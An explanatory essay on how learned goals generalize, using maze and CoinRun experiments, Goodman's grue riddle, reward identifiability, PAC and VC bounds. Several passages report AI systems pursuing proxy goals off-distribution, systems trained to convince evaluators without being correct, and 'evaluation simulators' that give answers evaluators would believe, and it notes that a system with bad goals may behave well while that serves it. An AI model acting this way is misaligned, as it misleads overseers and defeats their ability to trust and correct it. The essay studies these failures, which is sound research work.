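# Statistical learning theory and Bayesian induction as ways to predict how learned goals generalize

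## Goals that fit the training data and then come apart

Statistical learning theory and Bayesian induction are mathematical accounts of how to generalize from limited examples, and neither is specifically about goals. Statistical learning theory guarantees that a rule that fits enough examples will probably do well on further examples from the same source. Bayesian induction gives each candidate rule an initial degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in.

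Researchers have seen systems that learn from reward sometimes pursue something their designers never wanted, just as skillfully as before, when they meet situations unlike those they trained on. The broader topic is *goal generalization*, or how the objective that a trained system appears to pursue extends to such situations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as a forecasting problem, that of predicting from an agent's training what it will do in environments it has never met. How far statistical learning theory or Bayesian induction helps with such forecasts is an open question.

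### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. A simulated mouse moves through mazes on a small grid. A program generates a new maze each time and puts a piece of cheese in it, almost always in the top-left corner. The designers want the mouse to reach the cheese, and it earns a reward of 1 when it does.

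The mouse's *policy* gives the probability of each possible move at every position in every maze. A neural network computes these probabilities using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, here 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm lets the network act and then adjusts the weights to make the moves that led to reward more likely. The *training distribution* gives the probability that the generator produces each kind of maze, and a situation is *off-distribution* if it is rare or impossible under that distribution.

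"Go to the cheese" is the *intended goal*. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, because pursuing it earns nearly the same reward in training. When the cheese is in the corner, the same path serves both goals. A maze where the two goals require different behaviour is a *distinguishing situation*. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, but if the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner reaches it anyway. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a maze as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, which means that training in that maze creates no pressure away from the proxy.

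They measure failure by *regret*, the shortfall of a policy's expected reward from the best achievable. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in a distinguishing one. If one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing, its average regret is at most 0.001. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues can prove that a policy can be nearly optimal in training and still pursue the wrong goal when such mazes are rare enough. Whether the mouse learns to seek the cheese or the corner then depends on something other than reward. Part of it is luck, such as the network's random starting weights. The rest is *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learning method choose one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

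### Competence without the intended goal

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes if, in a changed environment, it collects little of the reward it was trained on but still acts capably, as though optimizing a different reward.

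A mouse that bumps into walls when the maze changes also collects little reward, but because it has lost its competence, not because it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by asking whether an observed path is better explained by an agent heading for some goal or by a "device" that reacts in fixed ways to its immediate surroundings. They tested this on scripted paths in a grid. Their method gave a 0.9999 probability of an agent for a path that ran efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route. The difference matters for safety because an agent that has lost its competence can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes.

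Goal misgeneralization is also different from reward misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. Those systems did well on the feedback, but it was a poor measure of what people wanted. The corner-running mouse was trained on the right reward, applied correctly in every training maze, but it does badly on that same reward as soon as the cheese moves.

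The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a computer-generated level and has to run and jump past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got through the levels, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

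The coin had at most a weak influence on the agents' behavior. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

A small change to the training data seemed to fix the problem in CoinRun. When 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues tried no share between zero and 2%, and CoinRun seems to be an easy case. In their own maze experiment, which had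 the cheese in the top-right corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, using a standard training method, saw misgeneralization in the top-left version until about 10% of mazes separated the cheese from the corner. About 1% was enough in a variant where the proxy was a dish instead of the corner, so these results don't establish a general threshold.

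The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to head for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the network's *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same experience, which Langosco and colleagues attribute to different inductive biases. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape.

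### A definition for any learning system

Langosco and colleagues wrote their definition for reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues offer one for any learning system, and they also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with teaching it from scratch. If the mouse's network cannot detect cheese outside the corner, its dash to the corner is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition but a failure of capability under Shah and colleagues'.

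One of their examples is a three-dimensional world with coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in an order it does not know at the start, and it gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often shares the world and visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert despite repeated penalties, even though its inputs included its own running reward, and it scored far below a random policy. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is again a loss of competence.

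The sphere agent's failure carries some extra weight as evidence because nobody designed the agent to fail this way. CoinRun with a fixed coin was built to produce the effect, as were several of Shah and colleagues' other examples, and they say that such examples give little information about how common the problem is. The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the language model Gopher was given ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with two unknowns whose values it had to request. Given an expression with no unknowns, it still began with a question, "What's 6?" The ten examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something".

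Shah and colleagues say the definition establishes only that either goal could emerge from training. They add that inductive biases will typically make one goal much more likely than the other, and suggest that a better understanding of those biases could make it possible to predict which.

### What it means for the mouse to have a goal

"The mouse has the goal of reaching the corner" could mean two things, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes. The *behavioural objective* is whatever the system's behaviour appears to optimize. The *mesa-objective* is a criterion represented inside the system, which the system uses to search among possible outputs or plans. A network may have no mesa-objective, since it may not run any search. Behavioural objectives are too easy to attribute, since even a bottle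 cap has one if "behave like a bottle cap" counts.

A behavioural goal is therefore useful only if it is a compact description that predicts what the system does across many situations. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives its choices an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for pure guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's degree of goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching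 the corner would predict the same moves and so score the same. Their scores can differ only in mazes where the two goals predict different moves.

A short description of a learned goal may need to include conditions. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner fork. The network reached the cheese in roughly 71% of them, so "go to the corner" is a poor summary. Three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, so "go to the cheese if it is close enough" would be a better summary.

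The researchers also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of internal values) about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. By raising a single value in one of these channels, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. So the network still encodes where the cheese is, even though the mouse often passes it by. This isn't enough for a mesa-objective, because tracking the cheese is not the same as searching through plans for reaching it.

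Some researchers think behaviour alone is not enough evidence of a system's goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that an agent may miss a target because it lacks the skill, and that a system with bad goals may behave well for as long as that serves them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to both behavioural and internal measures. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property, and that measures of it show only how well a formal model fits the system.

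Forecasters can tolerate much of this ambiguity. If "this cheese" and "any cheese" predict the same moves, the forecaster need not choose between them, and if they predict different moves, a test in a suitable maze will show which one fits. The objection is more serious for any argument that starts from a list of possible goals, because the list depends on how finely one describes them. Otherwise, defining goals by behaviour is mostly enough, since both theories of learning deal with functions from situations to actions. The objective a system represents internally becomes important if the system might behave well as part of a plan.

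### Two frameworks, and two uses of Bayes

Statistical learning theory starts from a *hypothesis class*, the set of functions or policies a learning method can choose from. Each has a *risk*, its expected error on a stated distribution, and an *empirical risk*, its average error on the training sample. The central theorems, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, bound the gap between the two. The bound tightens as the sample grows and loosens as the class gets richer. One measure of richness is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For the mouse, the error might be its regret in a maze. Low regret on enough training mazes then implies, with high probability, low regret on fresh mazes from the same generator. This is also true of the corner-running policy, because the cheese is almost always in the corner in the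 fresh mazes too.

Bayesian induction puts a weight on every hypothesis before the data, the *prior*. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results to sum to 1, and these are the *posterior*. A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. For two rival goals the rule takes a handy form:

posterior odds (corner : cheese) = prior odds × P(data | corner) / P(data | cheese)

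If the cheese lay in the corner in every training maze, the data were equally probable under both goals, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Unlike a PAC guarantee, these odds yield an answer about the mazes that distinguish the goals, but that answer comes entirely from the prior.

One use of Bayes' rule here is to model the network. The claim is that a trained network behaves roughly as if it had started from some prior over goals and updated on the training mazes. This is an empirical claim, and it could hold for some network designs but not others. Even if it holds, that doesn't show that the network calculates with Bayes' rule. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the parallel point that people's behaviour could agree with Bayesian inference even if they don't apply Bayes' rule in their heads, because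 mechanisms more like neural networks could closely approximate the same answers.

A forecaster can also use Bayesian induction to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization includes an observer who starts with a prior over the goals an agent might have, watches the agent's path, and updates. Suppose a forecaster who knows about CoinRun thinks there is a 70% chance that a mouse's goal is the corner and a 30% chance that it is the cheese. She watches the mouse in one maze with the cheese moved, and it runs to the corner. If a corner-seeking mouse would do that 95% of the time and a cheese-seeking mouse 5% of the time, her probability for the corner rises to about 98%. The calculation does not require the network to be Bayesian in any sense, and it would work just as well if a lookup table controlled the mouse.

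A forecaster may have good reasons to prefer simple hypotheses about the world, but those reasons do not show that training tends to produce simple goals, though the two claims are easy to confuse. If experiments showed that some kind of network tends to acquire complicated goals, a sensible Bayesian forecaster would expect such networks to have complicated goals.

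## Why training data alone do not settle which goal is learned

If the cheese was in the top-left corner of every training maze, every path that earned the mouse a reward led to both the cheese and the corner, so its training data fit either goal. Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* for cases when the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. They have mostly written about scientific theories, but some of their distinctions also apply to learned goals.

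### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the standard example in 1955. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time *t*, and every one was green. Goodman calls a thing *grue* if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.

Every emerald in the gemologist's notes is both green and grue, so the notes seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But if the next emerald is first examined after *t*, the first hypothesis implies that it will be green and the second implies that it will be blue.

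The date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to prefer "green", because whether a word's definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Goodman argued this using a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue and examined before *t*, or green and not examined before *t*. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen", which includes a date. The same dependence on language makes it hard to measure how simple a hypothesis is. Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better *entrenched*, because people have made many more predictions with it.

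In the maze example, "cheese" corresponds to "green" and "corner" to "grue". The training mazes correspond to emeralds examined before *t*, and a maze with the cheese away from the corner corresponds to an emerald first examined after *t*. Entrenchment does little to help here, because "corner" is as ordinary a word as "cheese", and human habits of speech have no obvious influence on a small network that has only received mazes as input.

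### Evidence that designers could collect, and evidence they could not

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Several combinations fit that total, but looking in the bag would show which one the shopper bought, so the underdetermination is *transient*. It is *permanent* if no possible evidence would help. For example, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no observation from inside the universe could show which is true.

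One maze with the cheese away from the corner can distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. If training includes a few such mazes, a learner that requires a perfect fit to the data would reject the corner goal. But when these mazes are rare, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses almost no average reward, so training may still produce the wrong goal even though the data in principle rule it out.

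If the training data contain no mazes that distinguish the intended goal from a rival, designers can add some, but only if they have thought of the rival. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of rival theories that their evidence also supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence that once supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. Each case of underdetermination was temporary, but new ones kept arising.

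Something similar could happen with goals. Designers who move the coin around in CoinRun will separate "get the coin" from "go right", but they may never think to separate the coin's colour from its shape. Adding data is a bit like adding points to a graph. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves, but infinitely many others still pass through all the points. Researchers have already produced quite a few rival goals that fit the same training data. This makes it less reassuring that, as some philosophers argue, a merely possible rival is no reason for doubt until someone produces it.

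Some goals differ only in situations that cannot occur in training. One example is "go to the cheese during training and to the corner afterwards", which is the closest analogue of grue, with *t* at the end of training. Any maze the designers add becomes a training maze, so no amount of training data can distinguish this goal from "go to the cheese". Behaviour after training could distinguish them, but by then the system may be in use.

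In other cases the situation can occur, but the designers cannot give correct feedback on it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" give the same answer wherever the engineer is right. They differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, which the engineer therefore can't label correctly. Better tools would help the engineer find more bugs, but Friedl and colleagues think people will probably never be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

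### From a policy back to a reward function

Even if the designers knew the mouse's complete policy, they would still have to infer its goal from what it does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* attempts this by inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how far this can succeed with unlimited data. They assume that the observer knows how the environment works and how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Even then, behaviour identifies the reward function only up to certain changes that leave the behaviour the same.

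One of these is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state (for the mouse, its position in a maze), with zero for states where the task ends. If R₁ is the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a, replace it with

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts each later step's reward. Suppose the mouse is two steps from the cheese, the cheese gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. Walking to the cheese then has a discounted reward of 0.9. If Φ is 0.5 on the square in between and 0 elsewhere, the mouse receives 0.45 for reaching the middle square and 0.5 for going on to the cheese, so the discounted total is still 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it turns back at the middle square instead, it loses 0.5, which is discounted to 0.45 and cancels the earlier gain. A reward function that gives reward for reaching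 an empty square can therefore produce the same behaviour as one that gives reward only for cheese.

Another transformation, *S′-redistribution*, changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their probability-weighted average the same. Outcomes with zero probability do not affect the average, so their rewards can be anything.

These two transformations account for all the ambiguity if the agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with how good it is. There is more ambiguity if the agent always acts optimally, because its policy shows which actions are best but not by how much. The cheese could be worth 1 or 100. If the observer sees only the paths the agent takes, the rewards in states the agent never visits are almost unconstrained.

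Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so a forecaster who is wrong only about Φ will still predict an optimal agent correctly. S′-redistribution is harmless only if actions have the same effects as in training. Suppose that a step to the right always moved the mouse one square in training, but a new maze has an icy floor on which the mouse sometimes slides two. Its behaviour in training gives no information about its reward for sliding. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's effects change, its expected reward in the new environment could be anything. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

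They also note that if the reachable states in the new environment are very different, the inferred reward will depend mostly on the inference method's inductive bias. This applies to mazes with the cheese outside the corner if the generator never produced them. Observing the agent in several environments could reduce the ambiguity, which is another reason to test the mouse with the cheese moved.

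### A lemma about ambiguous training

Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about the gap between training data and policy. They define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every distribution of situations it might face. The lemma has three premises:

1. **Ambiguity:** on every training distribution, the training objective and a rival objective have exactly the same optimal policies.
2. **Divergence:** on some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for the rival objective is far from optimal for the training objective.
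3. **Indifference:** the training method may produce any agent that is optimal for the training objective on the training distributions.

The method may therefore produce an agent that pursues the rival objective off-distribution. Suppose a mouse runs optimally to the corner in every possible maze. By ambiguity, it is also optimal for the cheese in all the training mazes, so by indifference the training method may produce it. By divergence, the mouse does very badly at reaching the cheese on some other distribution of mazes.

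The lemma requires every training maze to be ambiguous between the two goals. If even one maze in a thousand distinguishes them, a mouse that runs to the corner is not quite optimal for reaching the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about nearly optimal policies covers that case.

The lemma depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define in terms of what the training method may produce "for all the developers know". On that definition, the lemma is about the developers' ignorance. Indifference would be an odd thing to assume about a real training method itself, since a particular algorithm adjusting a particular network might almost always produce corner-runners or almost never produce them. Developers who know only that an agent does perfectly in training cannot rule out that it has the wrong goal. If they had good evidence that their method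 never produces corner-runners, the premise would be false and the lemma would give them no reason to worry. The lemma does not give a probability in either case.

The paper's main theorem also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between capable agents. Under that assumption, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training, the result may be an *evaluation simulator*, an agent that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. The abstract omits the assumption and presents the result as an impossibility for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour.

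A companion theorem holds without indifference. Under some technical conditions, if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. The training data then favour the wrong goal.

Assumptions about the rival goal can narrow the possibilities. Friedl and colleagues cite 2025 work by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that bounds an agent's behaviour off-distribution. The bounds hold only for proxy objectives that stay statistically correlated with the true objective when the distribution shifts. They would therefore not cover the worst case for the mouse, in which the cheese's new position is unrelated to the corner.

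### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, published by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s, seem to lead to an even more pessimistic conclusion. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts from the previous days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible sequences of tasty and not tasty, and 128 possible rules for making the predictions. Every rule makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the remaining one. If all the sequences are equally probable, every rule has an expected error rate of one half.

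This works because, whatever a rule predicts for a given day, exactly half of the sequences still possible have the opposite outcome. This is true whether the rule expects the past to continue or to reverse. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he imagines two scientists who have the same favourite algorithms but choose between them differently. The theorems imply that there is no basis, before any experience, for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

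Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weights. If all sequences are equally probable, knowing that two breakfasts were tasty doesn't help you predict whether the third will be, so the assumption already makes learning impossible. Every algorithm therefore does equally badly in such a world, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert gives no good reason to believe we live in one.

They keep a weaker result that does not need equal weights. For any algorithm whose only input is data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well, so no algorithm of this kind is universally good. But many standard methods also need a set of assumptions as input. A Bayesian needs a prior, and a method that minimizes error on the training sample needs a hypothesis class. Learning theory can show that such a method performs well relative to those assumptions. The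 theorems rule out learning without assumptions, but once the assumptions are in place, there can still be good reasons for choosing one method over another.

Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) applies this view to an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. The network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, and the training algorithm picks one of them. Designers can base their choice of architecture partly on their beliefs about the problem, but practical matters such as the amount of computation required also influence it.

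A hypothesis class that contains both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" does not determine which goal the mouse learns, so something else has to favour one over the other. But the no-free-lunch theorems are about whether an algorithm's answers will be right, while a forecaster wants to know what the answers will be. The forecaster can study the training algorithm and the network, and in a small maze could train a hundred mice and see where they go.

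### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem empirically in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a well-known paper outside the literature on goals. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training data but not used in training. They compared models that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Models with nearly identical test scores could behave quite differently in new conditions. They found the problem in several fields, including image recognition, medical imaging and language processing.

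An ordinary held-out test will not reveal it, because the test data share the training data's blind spots.

Work on goal misgeneralization has since extended the idea from predictions to goals. Friedl and colleagues' ambiguity premise is a strict version of underspecification that requires identical optimal policies instead of equal test scores. Variation across seeds also limits how accurate any forecast can be. If 60 of 100 seeds produced corner-runners and 40 produced cheese-seekers, a forecaster who did not know how a particular seed would turn out could do no better than give a 60% chance of a corner-runner. If all 100 produced corner-runners, the training would formally be just as ambiguous, but the outcome would be easy to predict.

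### Compatible goals need not be equally probable

Two goals that both fit the training data need not be equally likely. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin make the corresponding point about science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that two theories with exactly the same observable consequences can still differ in how well the evidence supports them, for instance because only one follows from a more general theory that has support of its own. John Earman replied that nobody can say how serious underdetermination is without specifying a method of induction, and he favoured a form of Bayesianism. For a Bayesian, evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well does not change their relative odds, which may have been uneven to begin with.

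Goodman's riddle has a similar weakness. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) criticises the argument that no account of induction can favour green. That argument requires green and grue to be perfectly symmetric, so that any evidence for one is equally evidence for the other. Cheese and corner have no such symmetry for a neural network. To find the cheese, the network has to pick it out from the input wherever it lies, while a fixed corner is always in the same place. Which goal is easier to learn depends on the network and the training method, and researchers can investigate it experimentally.

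Arguments that count the possible goals have the same problem, because a count gives a probability only with some way of weighting the goals. For example, in CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted the training levels equally well, but Langosco and colleagues' agents mostly went to the right-hand end.

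## What PAC and VC guarantees promise

A mouse that does well in thousands of training mazes will usually do well in more mazes from the same generator. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which this is almost certain, and a limit on how often the mouse will then fail.

### From a sample to its source

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, presents the theory for questions with two possible answers. For the mouse, the question can be whether a policy fails in a given maze, meaning that the mouse does not reach the cheese in time. Let D be the distribution of mazes that the generator produces. The *risk* of a policy h, written L_D(h), is the probability that h fails in a new maze from D. Its *empirical risk*, L_S(h), is the fraction of failures in a sample S of m mazes:

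L_S(h) = (number of mazes in S where h fails) / m

The theory assumes that the mazes are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that they all come from D and no maze affects which others appear. It assumes nothing about what D is like.

If the designers fix a policy in advance, its empirical risk will approach its risk as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. But a learner chooses its policy after seeing the sample, and the policy that performs best on the sample may have done so by chance. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, although any particular person almost certainly won't.

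The remedy is *uniform convergence*, which requires the sample to be representative for every policy in the hypothesis class H at once. For any margin ε and any failure probability δ, a large enough sample must satisfy

P( |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ) ≥ 1 − δ

whatever D is. It is then safe to use *empirical risk minimization*, which means picking a policy with the lowest empirical risk. The chosen policy's risk is at most ε above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best policy in the class, which in turn is at most ε above the best policy's risk. So the chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one available.

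A hypothesis class is *PAC learnable* if some learning method can get within any chosen ε of the best risk in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples from any distribution. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately correct" to ε.

### The bound for a finite class

The simplest guarantee is for a class with finitely many policies and a learner that finds one with no failures in the sample. It takes three steps to derive:

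1. Call a policy bad if its risk is above ε. A bad policy succeeds in one random maze with probability below 1 − ε, so it succeeds in all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad policies. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any bad policy gets through the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm).
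3. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the mouse has 2^1000 possible policies, one for each string of 1,000 bits, and the designers choose δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, and dividing their sum by ε gives about 69,800 episodes, each in a new maze. With probability at least 99%, every policy that succeeds in all of those mazes will fail in at most 1% of new ones. The sample is small compared with the number of policies because it grows only with the logarithm of that number, so doubling the number of policies adds only about 69 episodes.

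Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 0.5% of the generator's mazes, and a corner-running mouse fails in all of those and succeeds in the rest. Its risk is 0.5%, which is within the 1% that the guarantee allows. If people use the mouse only in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, it fails every time. The guarantee still holds, because it only bounds the failure rate on mazes drawn from D.

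A learner that accepted only policies with no training failures would reject this mouse, since it would fail in about 350 of 69,800 training mazes. The mouse would have a reasonable chance of being accepted only if the mazes in which it fails were rarer than about one in 70,000. Real training is much less strict, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice misgeneralized even when some of their training mazes had the cheese away from the corner.

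Reinforcement learning complicates the use of the bound in another way. The empirical risk is the failure rate of one fixed policy over the whole sample, but the mouse's policy keeps changing as it trains. A mouse that succeeded in its last thousand mazes might now fail in some of the earlier ones. To use the bound, the designers would have to run the final policy through all the training mazes again.

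### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds for every training distribution, but it only limits the average error. Failures in 1% of mazes could be spread evenly over all kinds of maze, or could include every maze with the cheese in the bottom-right corner.

The guarantee also leaves open which low-error policy the learner picks. In a sequel with the same main title, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026), Sterkenburg points out that empirical risk minimization does not specify how to break ties between hypotheses with equally low error, and that the analysis holds however they are broken. This helps anyone who only wants to limit the error. But if "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both have zero error in training, predicting the learned goal requires knowing how the learner breaks the tie.

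The 99% is the probability, before anyone draws the sample, that sampling and learning will produce a mouse with low average error, so even low average error is not quite guaranteed for the particular mouse that comes out of training. In *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Michael Strevens argues that, on a strict reading of learning theory, justification belongs to methods and not to the hypotheses they produce. Someone about to board an aircraft could then learn only that a good method produced the current theory of aerodynamics, which is less reassuring than evidence that the theory is true.

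### VC dimension

The finite-class formula gives no useful bound for a class with infinitely many hypotheses, because ln|H| is infinite. Bounds for such classes use the VC dimension instead, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if its hypotheses can label them "yes" or "no" in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

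Strevens describes VC dimension as a measure of "wiggle room". The class of rules that label every number above some cut-off "yes" and every other number "no" has VC dimension 1. Moving the cut-off can give any single number either label, but no cut-off labels the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so the class cannot shatter two points. The class of sine curves sin(αx) also has a single adjustable number, α, but its VC dimension is infinite, because the curves can oscillate fast enough to separate arbitrarily many suitably placed points in any way.

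If a hypothesis class is too flexible, the data do not constrain predictions. When a class shatters ten points and the learner has seen the labels of nine, one hypothesis that fits all nine predicts "yes" for the tenth and another predicts "no". A finite class H can shatter at most log₂|H| points, since labelling d points in every way takes 2^d hypotheses. A class of 2^1000 hypotheses therefore has a VC dimension of at most 1,000.

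By the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory*, a class is PAC learnable exactly if its VC dimension is finite, and also has uniform convergence exactly then. Empirical risk minimization is a successful method for every such class. The sample it needs is, up to constant factors,

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

The ε is squared here because the theorem does not assume that any hypothesis in the class is perfect. Halving the margin of error therefore takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much in the finite-class bound.

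### Simpler classes earn better guarantees

Sterkenburg uses the theorem to defend a version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simplicity. He considers people who know something about their problem and want a learning method that is provably good relative to that knowledge. They can get such a guarantee only if they express their knowledge as a class with finite VC dimension, and for a given amount of data, a lower VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee. They therefore have a reason to choose a simple class if their knowledge allows it, even without assuming that the world is simple.

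However, the guarantee is only relative to the class chosen. The risk of the learned hypothesis is the sum of two parts:

L_D(learned) = (lowest risk in the class) + (learned hypothesis's excess over that lowest risk)

A simpler hypothesis class makes it easier to learn a hypothesis nearly as good as the best one in the class, but even the best one may have a large error. The theory does not help with choosing a class that contains a good hypothesis.

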